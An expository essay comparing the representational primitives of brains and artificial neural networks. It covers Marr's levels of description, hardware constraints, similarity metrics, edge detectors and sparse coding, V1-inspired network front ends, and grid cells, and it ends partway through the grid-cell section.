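# Do brains and artificial systems use the same representational primitives?

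## The question, and how the two kinds of hardware differ

A representational primitive is a basic element or relation from which a mind or a machine builds its other representations. In brains, the candidates include cells that respond to an edge at one angle, cells that mark a position in space, and stored sequences of events. An artificial network (a neural network trained in software and run on digital chips) also builds complicated representations from simpler ones, which researchers can look for inside the network. Neuroscientists and AI researchers who compare brains with artificial networks disagree about how much the two have in common and why.

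The question came up in a 2019 exchange on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of writing on AI safety. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had posted an essay on causal diagrams, which he wanted to use to describe any computation, including those inside an agent. These diagrams are directed graphs without loops, with arrows running from causes to effects. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms with AI safety in mind, commented that the brain probably has a few low-level primitives, such as temporal sequences and spatial relations, and combines them to get cause and effect, hierarchy, analogy, composition and recursion. He said this was his own opinion, and a controversial one, and that it made him instinctively sceptical of any theory that bases everything on one type of relation.

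Wentworth liked the strategy of starting with a few primitives and seeing what they can represent. But he added that a brain and a hypothetical AI might not use the same ones, because they run on very different hardware. Byrnes agreed that they might not, and pointed out that two algorithms can differ at many levels.

### Levels of description

The idea of levels is older than the exchange and is usually credited to the neuroscientist David Marr. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. He used numerals as an example. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The primitives of the Arabic system are ten digits and a rule that each place stands for a power of ten; binary has two digits and powers of two. All three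 systems can represent the same number, but the choice of primitives affects what is easy to see or do with it. In Arabic numerals, it is easier to see that 1000 is a power of ten than that 1024 is a power of two. In binary, 1024 is easy to recognize as a power of two because it is written as a one followed by ten zeros. Multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

Marr then separated three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register:

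- **What it computes, and why.** The register adds. It adds because the rules for a fair bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items makes no difference, a returned item cancels its price) turn out to define addition.
- **Which representation and algorithm it uses.** The register might use Arabic digits, start with the rightmost column and carry.
- **What physical parts do the work.** These could be wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm with a brain and a pencil.

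Marr thought that the three levels constrain one another only loosely. Byrnes and Wentworth disagree about how loosely, and Marr had given a more exact answer in an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976). His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Somebody with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial algorithm. Somebody with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that does everything in parallel. Both methods carry out the same computation. Marr's general rule was that the problem determines the computation, the hardware strongly determines the low-level mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both.

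If that is right, Wentworth's worry has some force but doesn't settle the question. Primitives belong to the middle level, where working on the same problem makes shared primitives more likely, but differences in hardware may make them less likely. One has to look at particular primitives to see which effect is stronger.

Byrnes gave a finer scale, with sorting a list as the example. Quicksort is an algorithm that picks one item, divides the others into smaller and larger, and repeats this on each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Two systems could then differ in four grades:

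1. **The same program with another compiler.** Two compilers translate one quicksort program into slightly different machine code.
2. **The same algorithm on another chip.** One version of quicksort suits an ordinary processor, and another suits an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.
3. **Another algorithm for the same job.** One system runs quicksort on a processor while the other runs mergesort on an FPGA.
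4. **No sorting at all.** One system solves the larger problem in a way that never involves putting the list in order.

Byrnes thought it very unlikely that engineers would copy the brain down to its firing patterns and synapses (the compiler level or closer). He thought it much more likely that they would roughly copy the brain's algorithm on different hardware, or use a different algorithm for the same job. He also thought an advanced AI could be radically different from the brain in every way.

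The scale helps in discussing convergence, which is when separately formed systems arrive at the same representation. A claim of convergence means little unless it specifies which aspect is the same. For example, earlier analyses of the circuits in networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to comparisons at different levels of abstraction, since the circuits differ but a more abstract description fits all of them.

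The opposite mistake is to infer from similar behaviour that two systems work the same way inside. People often behave as if they followed symbolic rules, and psychologists have taken this as evidence that the mind runs a symbolic algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that modern neural networks behave in similar ways, which undermines the inference. The symbolic system may correctly describe the problem that people solve, and the mind may approximate that system with something more like a neural network.

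*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation, and it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention.

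Marr's levels don't fit neural networks perfectly. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and some cognitive scientists would rather split the middle level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. In an artificial network, the learned weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another) are both the program and the wiring diagram, and the chip underneath is a further layer.

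### Slow cells and fast chips

Neurons fire slowly, only partly because of physical limits. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), a neuron could in theory fire 500 times a second, and would carry the most information at about 250, but the actual average is 4. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey attributes the gap to the need to get energy from food. In his account, evolution maximised the information sent per unit of energy, which is greatest at rates below 10 a second. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, also save energy by releasing their chemical messenger only about 20% of the time when a signal arrives.

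The slowness of neurons rules out some algorithms. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency*, a long LessWrong essay on the physical limits of computation, imagined an image-processing method that needs fewer operations overall but has to do 1,000 of them one after another. The commenter argued that evolution would not have found it because brains are too slow. The arithmetic supports this, at least for animals that need to react quickly. If each step takes one spike, 1,000 steps take two seconds at the theoretical top speed and over four minutes at the average rate. There may be exceptions, since another commenter pointed to *Portia* spiders, which piece together what they see by slow scanning. A chip with a clock of a billion ticks a second is fast enough for such a method. The brain compensates for its slow parts by using many of them in parallel. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy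 Budget per Neuron* gives a count of about 16 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex.

The noise is harder to interpret, because the brain is more exact than its unreliable synapses suggest. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, from electron microscope images. They looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made onto the same branch of the same cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, and size is a good proxy for strength, so the two should be the same size if learning sets strength precisely. They were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3%. Sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. With only 8.3% variation within pairs, that range fits about 26 distinguishable strengths,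 or 4.7 bits per synapse. There were only 17 pairs, from three animals, but their sizes matched far better than those of random pairs.

How does an unreliable synapse get so precise? Bartol and colleagues suggest averaging over time. If each arriving spike triggers a release with probability *p*, the number of spikes needed to bring the relative variation down to CV is

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²).

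With *p* = 0.2 and CV = 0.083, *n* is 581 spikes, which take about two and a half minutes at four spikes a second. This is a minimum because the calculation includes only one source of noise. A brain can therefore store a fairly exact value, but any single signal may fail to get through, which seems to favour primitives that spread a quantity over many cells or many spikes.

Digital chips have almost no noise of this kind. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a graphics processor at normal voltage would make about two bit errors a month even if each transistor switched with a single electron, and real transistors use a few hundred. Standard arithmetic on chips uses 32-bit numbers, but engineers often run trained networks with 8 or even 4 bits per weight, so the two kinds of hardware differ less in precision than their reputations suggest.

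Brains and chips also both use more energy moving information than computing with it. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) compares the two uses in the brain, and its preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives figures of 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. For chips, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Both systems can therefore save energy by moving less information. If they turn out to share a primitive that reduces communication, this hardware constraint could explain it just as well as the structure of the world.

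Distance affects communication differently in the two kinds of hardware, though. In the brain, a signal needs more energy the farther it travels, as *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* explains, so connections are dense between neighbours and few over long distances. *Making BREAD* adds that the brain packs its wiring into three dimensions, unlike current chips. The connections of an artificial network are numbers in memory, and a link between two "distant" units takes about the same resources as a link between two near ones. Designers often connect every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. A cortex could not be wired this way. *Cellular computation and cognition* calculates that a full table of its possible connections would have 10 billion rows and 10 billion columns, and nearly all the entries would be zero.

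Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. In the hippocampus, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on when signals arrive relative to the receiving cell's spikes, information that is available at the synapse itself. The standard training method for artificial networks is backpropagation. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight accordingly. On an ordinary computer, each adjustment requires moving data between memory and processor, a drawback that *AHaH Computing* stresses.

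Anyone with a trained network's weight file can copy it exactly and run the network on a thousand machines. No comparable method exists for copying brains. Mapping a brain's synapses requires fixing the tissue after death and cutting it into thin slices, and Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

The remaining row of the comparison is power. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* says the brain uses about 12 watts, less than the usual figure of 20.

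| | Brain | Digital chips | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling speed | 4 spikes a second on average; 500 at most | A billion or more clock ticks a second | Quanta Magazine (neurons) |
| Power | About 12 W | 150 W for a laptop processor; 21 million W for the Frontier supercomputer | *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* |
| Wiring | About 10,000 times as many connections as cells, in three dimensions | About as many connections as logic gates, mostly in two dimensions | Marr |
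| Precision | At least 26 strengths per synapse (4.7 bits) | 32 bits in standard arithmetic, often fewer for trained weights | Bartol and colleagues; *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* |
| Noise | About 80% of signals at a synapse fail | Errors so rare that software can ignore them | Quanta Magazine (synapses) |
| Parallelism | 16 billion neurons in the cortex, working at once | Many arithmetic units at once, but one network layer after another | *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (neurons) |
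| Learning signals | Local: timing of spikes at the synapse | Global: an error worked back from the output through all layers | Bartol and colleagues (synapses) |
| Copying what it has learned | Mapping destroys the brain, and the map is not enough | Exact and cheap | Zanichelli and colleagues (brains) |

The figures in the power row are hard to compare because the machines do different amounts and kinds of work. There is no agreed way to convert what neurons do into operations per second, the measure engineers use to rate computers. Marr concluded from his 1982 wiring figures that serial processing is often better for conventional computers, but graphics processors have weakened that conclusion considerably.

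### Differences that are not hardware

Brains and artificial networks differ in at least four ways besides their hardware, so if a primitive appears in brains but not in artificial networks, the hardware may not be the reason.

One difference is training data. A language model learns from text, while a child learns from a continuous stream of sight, sound and touch, much of which depends on the child's own movements.

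Their goals also differ. A language model in its main phase of training learns to predict the next piece of text. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, also describes the brain as a prediction engine, but he thinks most of its predictions serve to keep the body running. The brain uses only about 5% more energy on a demanding task than at rest, which is at least compatible with his view.

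The body is then a separate difference, but Marr's three levels have no distinct place for it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, argues that his lowest level groups together a system's physical causal structure, the functions that keep an organism alive, and the organism's coupling to its environment. A robot with ordinary chips could be coupled to its environment without having living cells.

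The last difference is evolutionary history. When Wentworth explained in the 2019 exchange how a brain and an AI might differ, he barely relied on hardware. He guessed that some abstractions and algorithms are so useful that both would need them, but that the brain would have built some of these as hacks on top of methods that had evolved earlier, whereas an AI's designer could put them in directly. His example was simple causal reasoning built on an older ability to store sequences, though he thought tree search and logic might be better examples. This argument depends on the order in which abilities evolved, so it would hold even if neurons were as fast and exact as transistors.

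History and hardware are also hard to separate in practice. The average neuron fires 4 times a second partly because spikes use energy and partly because our ancestors were short of food.

If a brain and an artificial network share a primitive, the difference in hardware was not enough to prevent it. But if they don't share one, the cause could be hardware, data, goals, body or history, and the comparison alone can't show which. Better evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, for example by training two artificial networks on the same chips with different data, or by adding one of the brain's physical limits to a network.

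### How researchers decide that two systems are alike

Most comparisons use one of four tools, and each tool defines "the same" differently. A made-up example shows how much these definitions can differ. An animal or a robot can stand at five positions along a track. System A has five units, each active at only one position. System B has a single unit, whose activity is 1 at the first position, 2 at the second, and so on up to 5.

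An experimenter measures **single-unit tuning** by varying the input and recording what makes one cell or one artificial unit respond. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to classify cells in the visual cortex by the pattern of light and dark to which each cell responds. Two systems count as alike if their units have the same tuning. A and B fail this test, since no unit in A responds like the one in B. Marr cautioned that a cell's tuning to a feature does not show that later stages of processing use the cell's output to detect that feature.

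**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activity gives a particular quantity. Researchers fit the weights on some inputs and check them on others. A and B do equally well on this test, since weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for A and a single weight of 1 for B both give the position perfectly. By this measure, two systems are alike if the same information can be read from each with a weighted sum, however the units divide it up.

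**Brain predictivity** measures how well a fitted linear map from a network's activity predicts recorded brain activity. If A is the network and B is the brain, the score is perfect, because a weighted sum of A's units gives B's unit exactly. If B is the network and A is the brain, the best linear map explains only 25% of the variance. The score therefore depends on the direction of the map. A network scores well if it contains whatever is needed to reconstruct the brain's responses, even if it also contains a lot more.

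**Representational similarity** compares the geometry of two systems' responses. It measures how different each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, and the score is how well the two systems' lists of differences agree. In A, the responses to any two positions are equally different, whereas in B the difference grows with the distance between them along the track. So A and B do not match, even though both encode only position.

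In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against confusing brain predictivity with the geometric measures. A high prediction score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, and a high geometric score means that the two organise the information the same way. He mentions a review that counted more than 30 similarity measures in use, several nearly equivalent under different names, and he recommends reporting more than one. The scores also have faults, which matter most for the claim that all capable systems converge. None of the four tools can show that a system uses what the tool finds in it. To show that, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

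## Edge detectors in the visual cortex and in image networks

Edge detectors are the best-known example of a primitive that brains and artificial networks share. In the brain, an edge detector is a cell that responds to a line or edge at one angle in one small part of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel came across these cells in 1958 while recording from cats' primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They had been showing the cats small circular spots of light and dark, but the cortical cells had not responded. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they had spent several hours on one cell when they slid in a black dot and the cell went off "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin moving shadow that the edge of the glass slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

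Spots had seemed a sensible choice because cells in the retina respond well to them. Every visual cell has a receptive field, the region of the visual field where light affects its firing. A typical retinal output cell has a field shaped like a small disc with a ring around it. *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics* explains that light on the disc makes an "ON" cell fire and light on the ring suppresses it. An "OFF" cell does the reverse. These centre-surround cells have no preferred angle. In V1, Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells, which have fields made of parallel strips and respond to an edge at one angle in one place. They also found complex cells, which prefer one angle too but respond to an edge anywhere in a larger field.

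Hubel and Wiesel also guessed that a simple cell gets its input from several centre-surround cells whose fields lie in a row. A bar of light excites all of these cells at once when it lies along the row, but only one or two when it lies across it. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* turns this scheme into a working program.

Cells tuned to one angle are common in the animal kingdom. Jan's short AI Alignment Forum post, *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, lists studies that found them in fruit flies, turtles, pigeons and macaques. Their arrangement varies more, and cells with different preferred angles form pinwheel patterns across the surface of V1 in only some mammals.

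The artificial counterpart appears in convolutional networks. A network of this type slides a set of small filters over an image, and each filter is a grid of weights that produces one weighted sum at each position. The weights start out random. After training, the first layer reliably contains colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, according to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which sorts the units of a Google image classifier into families. A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards its edges:

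*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2*s*²) × cos(2π*x* / *w*)

The cosine makes stripes with a period of *w* pixels, and the exponential confines them to a patch of roughly size *s*. Rotating the pattern gives a detector for another angle. Neuroscientists use the same function to describe simple cells, so the brain and image networks match here in the tuning of single units.

### Why natural images lead to edges

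The best-known explanation is from 1996. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that V1 describes each image with as few active cells as possible. They treated a small patch of an image, *I*, as a sum of basic patterns φ, each multiplied by an activity *a*:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *aᵢ* φ*ᵢ*(*x*, *y*)

The patterns stay the same from image to image (apart from slow learning) and the activities change. A computer then has to find the patterns and activities that minimise a cost, which Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, write as

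*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ *aᵢ* φ*ᵢ*(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σ *S*(*aᵢ* / σ*ᵢ*)

The first term, the reconstruction error, compares the patch with the sum of patterns, pixel by pixel, and gets larger as the match gets worse. The second term penalizes activity. Each σ*ᵢ* sets the scale for one unit's typical activity, *S* turns the activity into a penalty, and λ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy.

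The penalty has to favour a few strongly active units over many weakly active ones. One function they tried was *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). If two units each have an activity of 1, their squares add up to 2 and the penalty is 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. If only one unit is active, with an activity of √2, the squares still add up to 2 but the penalty is log 3, or about 1.10.

Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the patterns stay fixed while the activities settle according to

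change in *aᵢ* ∝ *bᵢ* − Σ *Cᵢⱼ* *aⱼ* − (λ / σ*ᵢ*) *S*′(*aᵢ* / σ*ᵢ*)

Here *bᵢ* measures how well pattern *i* matches the patch. The middle term subtracts what the other active patterns already account for, where *Cᵢⱼ* measures how much patterns *i* and *j* overlap. The last term pushes each activity towards zero. After a batch of patches, the program changes each pattern slightly towards what the reconstruction missed while that pattern was active.

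This favors edge detectors because a few active units are enough to describe a patch with one sharp edge if their patterns are short oriented strips. Describing the same patch with single pixels would take many active units. So would describing it with waves that cover the whole patch, because a sharp edge only appears when waves of many frequencies line up at the same point.

Olshausen and Field's program learned 192 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The patterns began as random noise. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of them were localised, oriented and selective for one scale of detail, and together they covered all positions, angles and scales. The match with real cells was close but not exact. On average, each pattern covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (how finely the stripes are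 packed), against about 1.5 for simple cells, and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, against about 2. The model didn't explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement, or how complex cells work.

Researchers disagree about whether a cortex could run this procedure. Olshausen and Field wrote that both steps could run in a network with local connections, but critics have objected that each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of distant cells. An objective can therefore explain which primitive appears even if the cortex produces it by a different procedure.

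### Image statistics and the cost of activity

Olshausen and Field's control experiments help to separate the two possible causes. One control kept the natural images but dropped the penalty. Principal components analysis uses only correlations between pairs of pixels to find the patterns that capture the most variation between patches. On natural images, these patterns spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble anything in the cortex.

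Principal components analysis fails because pairs of pixels carry too little information about edges. Pairwise statistics determine how strong each frequency is in an image, but not how the waves at those frequencies line up. When Olshausen and Field shifted the waves at random, which destroys the edges, the analysis gave patterns that looked the same as before. They also took a picture of squiggly lines and synthesised an image with the same statistics for all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, but the new image had no lines in it. When they matched the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks of pixels instead, the lines came back.

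The other control kept the penalty but replaced the natural images with artificial ones. Images made from a few bright pixels gave single-pixel patterns, images made from a few gratings (regular stripes) gave gratings, and images made from a few Gabor patterns gave Gabor patterns. The penalty therefore favours whichever small set of patterns the images are made of, rather than edges in particular. In natural images, those patterns are short edges at many angles.

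The exact form of the sparsity penalty hardly matters. Olshausen and Field got similar results with three different functions, and *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) reports localised, oriented fields from every algorithm tested, including some with much stricter penalties.

The penalty can be read as an energy constraint, since firing fewer cells saves energy. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) interprets it this way, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account that edge detectors are the best way to decompose natural images under energy constraints. But Olshausen and Field argued for sparseness mainly because it makes the units' activities more independent of one another, which helps later stages of processing. Ordinary image classifiers are stronger evidence that energy constraints aren't essential.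 They are trained to label images correctly, usually with no penalty on activity, yet they still learn Gabor filters. Their units are inactive on many inputs, so sparseness may still play a part, but it doesn't have to come from a shortage of energy.

A system's wiring affects how many copies of an edge detector it needs. Many of Olshausen and Field's 192 patterns were the same pattern in different positions, because the program treated each patch separately. A convolutional network reuses one filter everywhere, and when *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* built this reuse into sparse coding, the resulting patterns were more varied than simple Gabor filters. A brain can't apply one cell at every position, so it needs separate cells for different positions.

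Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, are a useful test of this explanation. A typical vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies each one by the same learned table of weights. Olshausen and Field used patches of the same size, so if edges come from the statistics of images, one might expect oriented filters in this table too. But the table only has to produce something later layers can use, and filters that look nothing like edges could do that without losing information. The results from convolutional networks don't settle which kind of filter the table learns.

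### What a narrow optic nerve changes

The retina receives the same natural images as V1 but uses centre-surround cells, so image statistics alone can't explain V1's edge detectors. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, tested whether the optic nerve could account for the difference, since all visual information has to pass through its limited number of fibres before the cortex can spread it over many more cells.

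Lindsey and colleagues built a convolutional network in two parts and trained both together to classify greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The first part represented the retina and had two layers. The second part represented the visual areas of the brain and had zero to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two layers that produced the label. A channel is one filter applied across the whole image, much like one type of retinal cell. They varied the number of channels at the output of the retina and trained ten networks of each design, each from different random weights.

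With 32 channels, which created no bottleneck, the retina's output had mostly oriented receptive fields. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, it had centre-surround fields, and mostly oriented fields appeared one layer later, at the first stage of the "brain". The oriented units took input mainly from centre-surround units arranged in a row, as Hubel and Wiesel had guessed. The pattern held at every depth except zero. At depth zero, the network had no convolutional layer after the bottleneck, and the retinal fields varied from run to run.

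Reducing the channels reduces both the number of cells and the number of cell types. To separate the two effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every retinal unit in another version learn its own filter, which removed the limit on types but kept the limit on numbers. Centre-surround fields still appeared, and they fell into two groups that matched the ON and OFF cells of real retinas. When they added another narrow layer to represent the thalamus, the relay between the retina and the cortex, it also developed centre-surround fields. Oriented fields appeared only at the stage where the number of units increased.

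Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether energy use could explain centre-surround fields. An earlier model by other researchers had produced these fields by adding noise to images and penalising firing. When Lindsey and colleagues did both in their network without a bottleneck, its retinal fields stayed oriented at every setting that still let the network do its task. This doesn't refute the earlier model, because their network differed from it in many ways. But in their set-up, changing the number of fibres changed the primitive, while penalising activity did not. This is fairly strong evidence that hardware can determine a primitive, because all the networks ran on ordinary chips and learned the same task from the same pictures.

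The retina's output also depended on how many layers the "brain" had. With more layers, the output was closer to a simple linear filter of the image and retained more of the picture. With fewer, the retina did more of the recognition itself, so its output separated the classes better but lost more information. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with primates and mice. In primates, about half of the retina's output cells are midget cells, which respond almost linearly, and the share is more than 95% in the central retina. In mice, the most common type, at 13% of output cells, is a specialised cell that probably detects predators overhead.

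The comparison fits the model, but it is weak evidence by itself. Primates also have strongly nonlinear retinal cells, and Lindsey and colleagues say firm conclusions are hard to draw without recordings from complete retinas of several species viewing the same scenes. Mice and primates also differ in their predators, their habitats and how much they rely on smell or touch. *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) removed these differences by training networks of two to five layers on the same colour pictures. First-layer units in the two-layer networks responded strongly to a smaller share of images than first-layer units in the deeper networks, and a linear probe could identify an image's class more accurately from their responses. The networks were tiny and classified only 55 to 60% of new pictures correctly, so the results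 support the direction of the effect rather than its size in animals.

### A detector that researchers found in networks first

Researchers knew from neuroscience to look for edge detectors in image networks. For at least one other feature, knowledge may have passed from AI to neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) described a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other contains only coarse, smooth patterns. Nobody had documented such units before. They could help find the boundaries of objects, since a furry animal in focus against a blurred background produces this contrast even if both are equally bright.

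Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They were studying how much an image can change while a cell keeps responding to it, not looking for high-low frequency detectors. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of V1 cells and trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each cell's response. They then used the networks to generate 20 images per cell that were as different as possible but should all excite the cell strongly, and showed these to the same cells the next day. On average, the cells responded to these images 75% as strongly as to the single best image, close to the predicted 85%.

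In many cells, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any crop from a particular texture. About three quarters of the cells preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then made images in which a bird's outline separated two sets of stripes, and the networks predicted that 99.1% of the cells would respond most to a crop containing a boundary. The best boundary was a difference in spatial frequency alone for 39.2% of the cells and a difference in angle alone for 21.6%. Most simulated simple cells preferred stripes without a boundary.

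Ding and colleagues note the parallel with the artificial detectors and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. However, the model of the mouse was itself a convolutional network and could have introduced preferences that real cells lack. Tests on live mice largely remove this concern for the two-part fields, since images built from a fixed part and a texture excited real cells almost as well as the original 20. The result for the striped birds comes only from the model. Both kinds of detector respond to fine detail next to coarse detail, but this parallel doesn't establish that the artificial units also respond to any crop of a texture on one side.

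### Copying V1 into a network

VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests whether an image network benefits from copying the brain's edge detectors instead of learning its own. It replaces the front of an ordinary image network with a fixed model of V1 and trains only the layers behind it.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how the model copies more of V1 than the shape of its filters. The front end begins with a bank of Gabor filters, whose angles, sizes and spatial frequencies are drawn at random from the distributions that neuroscientists have measured in V1 cells. Half of its 512 channels then behave like simple cells and half like complex cells. Finally, a generator adds noise that grows with the signal, as it does in neurons.

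Researchers hoped that such a network would make fewer mistakes on altered images. Engineers test this with common corruptions, such as blur, and with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make the network misclassify an image. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, calls VOneNet's improvement against adversarial attacks remarkable. It also reports that removing the filters for fine detail made the network more robust to blur but more vulnerable to attackers who know its weights. A later version combines several models of V1, each suited to a particular attack or corruption, which suggests that no single setting of the primitive works best against all of them.

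*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that a network's front end has to match V1, not just resemble it, to improve robustness. Robustness was measured on small images with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. If this is right, saying that brains and networks both have edge detectors is true but too coarse. A population of cells also responds to a mix of angles, sizes and frequencies, and a network can learn the familiar striped filters without learning the mix that helps with corrupted images.

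The noise seems less essential. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* removed the noise generator from its VOneNets and reported better robustness when it placed a model of the retina in front of the V1 model. Engineers can also let the filters change and use brain recordings to guide training. The survey describes a network that learned to classify photographs and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time. It relied more on the important regions of an image and less on irrelevant disturbances, even though no one specified any Gabor filters by hand.

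## Grid cells and the representation of position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that help an animal keep track of where it is. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a triangular lattice on a flat floor. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal because each firing place has six nearest neighbours. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in rats in 2005. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) lists later findings of grid cells in mice and bats, and of similar cells in monkeys that respond to where the animal is looking.

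Grid cells come in groups called modules, and a rat has only a handful. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of twenty years of theories, treats this as one of the main facts to explain. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted from the others, so that together they cover the whole floor. Spacing differs between modules. Early measurements suggested that each spacing is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, though it is unclear whether the ratio is constant.

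The hippocampus has a simpler kind of position cell, the place cell, which fires in one place or a few scattered places that do not form a lattice.

### Path integration

Most researchers think grid cells support path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks ten steps north in the dark and then four steps south knows that the starting point is six steps to the south.

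Some of the evidence comes from lesions of the medial entorhinal cortex, which impair path integration in rodents. In a more precise experiment, researchers removed one type of receptor from this region in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". Sorscher and colleagues were more cautious three years earlier, because it is hard to separate grid cells cleanly from the rest of the region.

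Continuous attractor networks also give a good account of the circuit. In these networks, the cells of a module excite and inhibit one another so that a bump of activity sustains itself. A second set, called conjunctive cells, fires only when the animal is at a lattice point and heading in a particular direction. Each conjunctive cell excites the grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in that direction, so the animal's movement pushes the bump along. Real entorhinal cortex contains conjunctive cells, and connections estimated from their spike timing have this shifted pattern. Fruit flies use a similar circuit, arranged in a ring, to track their heading.

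### Why the code repeats

Combining grid cell modules helps to identify an animal's position, even though each cell fires in many places. Suppose an animal is on a one-dimensional track with numbered places, starting at 0. One module has three cells and repeats every three places, and another has four cells and repeats every four. The first module stores the remainder when the position is divided by 3, and the second stores the remainder when it is divided by 4, so position 7 is represented as (1, 3).

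| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module with period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Module with period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No pair of numbers repeats before position 12, so seven cells distinguish 12 places. A code with one place cell for each place would need 12 cells. The saving grows quickly with more modules: periods of 3, 4, 5 and 7 need only 19 cells to distinguish 420 places. (Some artificial networks use periodic codes for numbers, too.)

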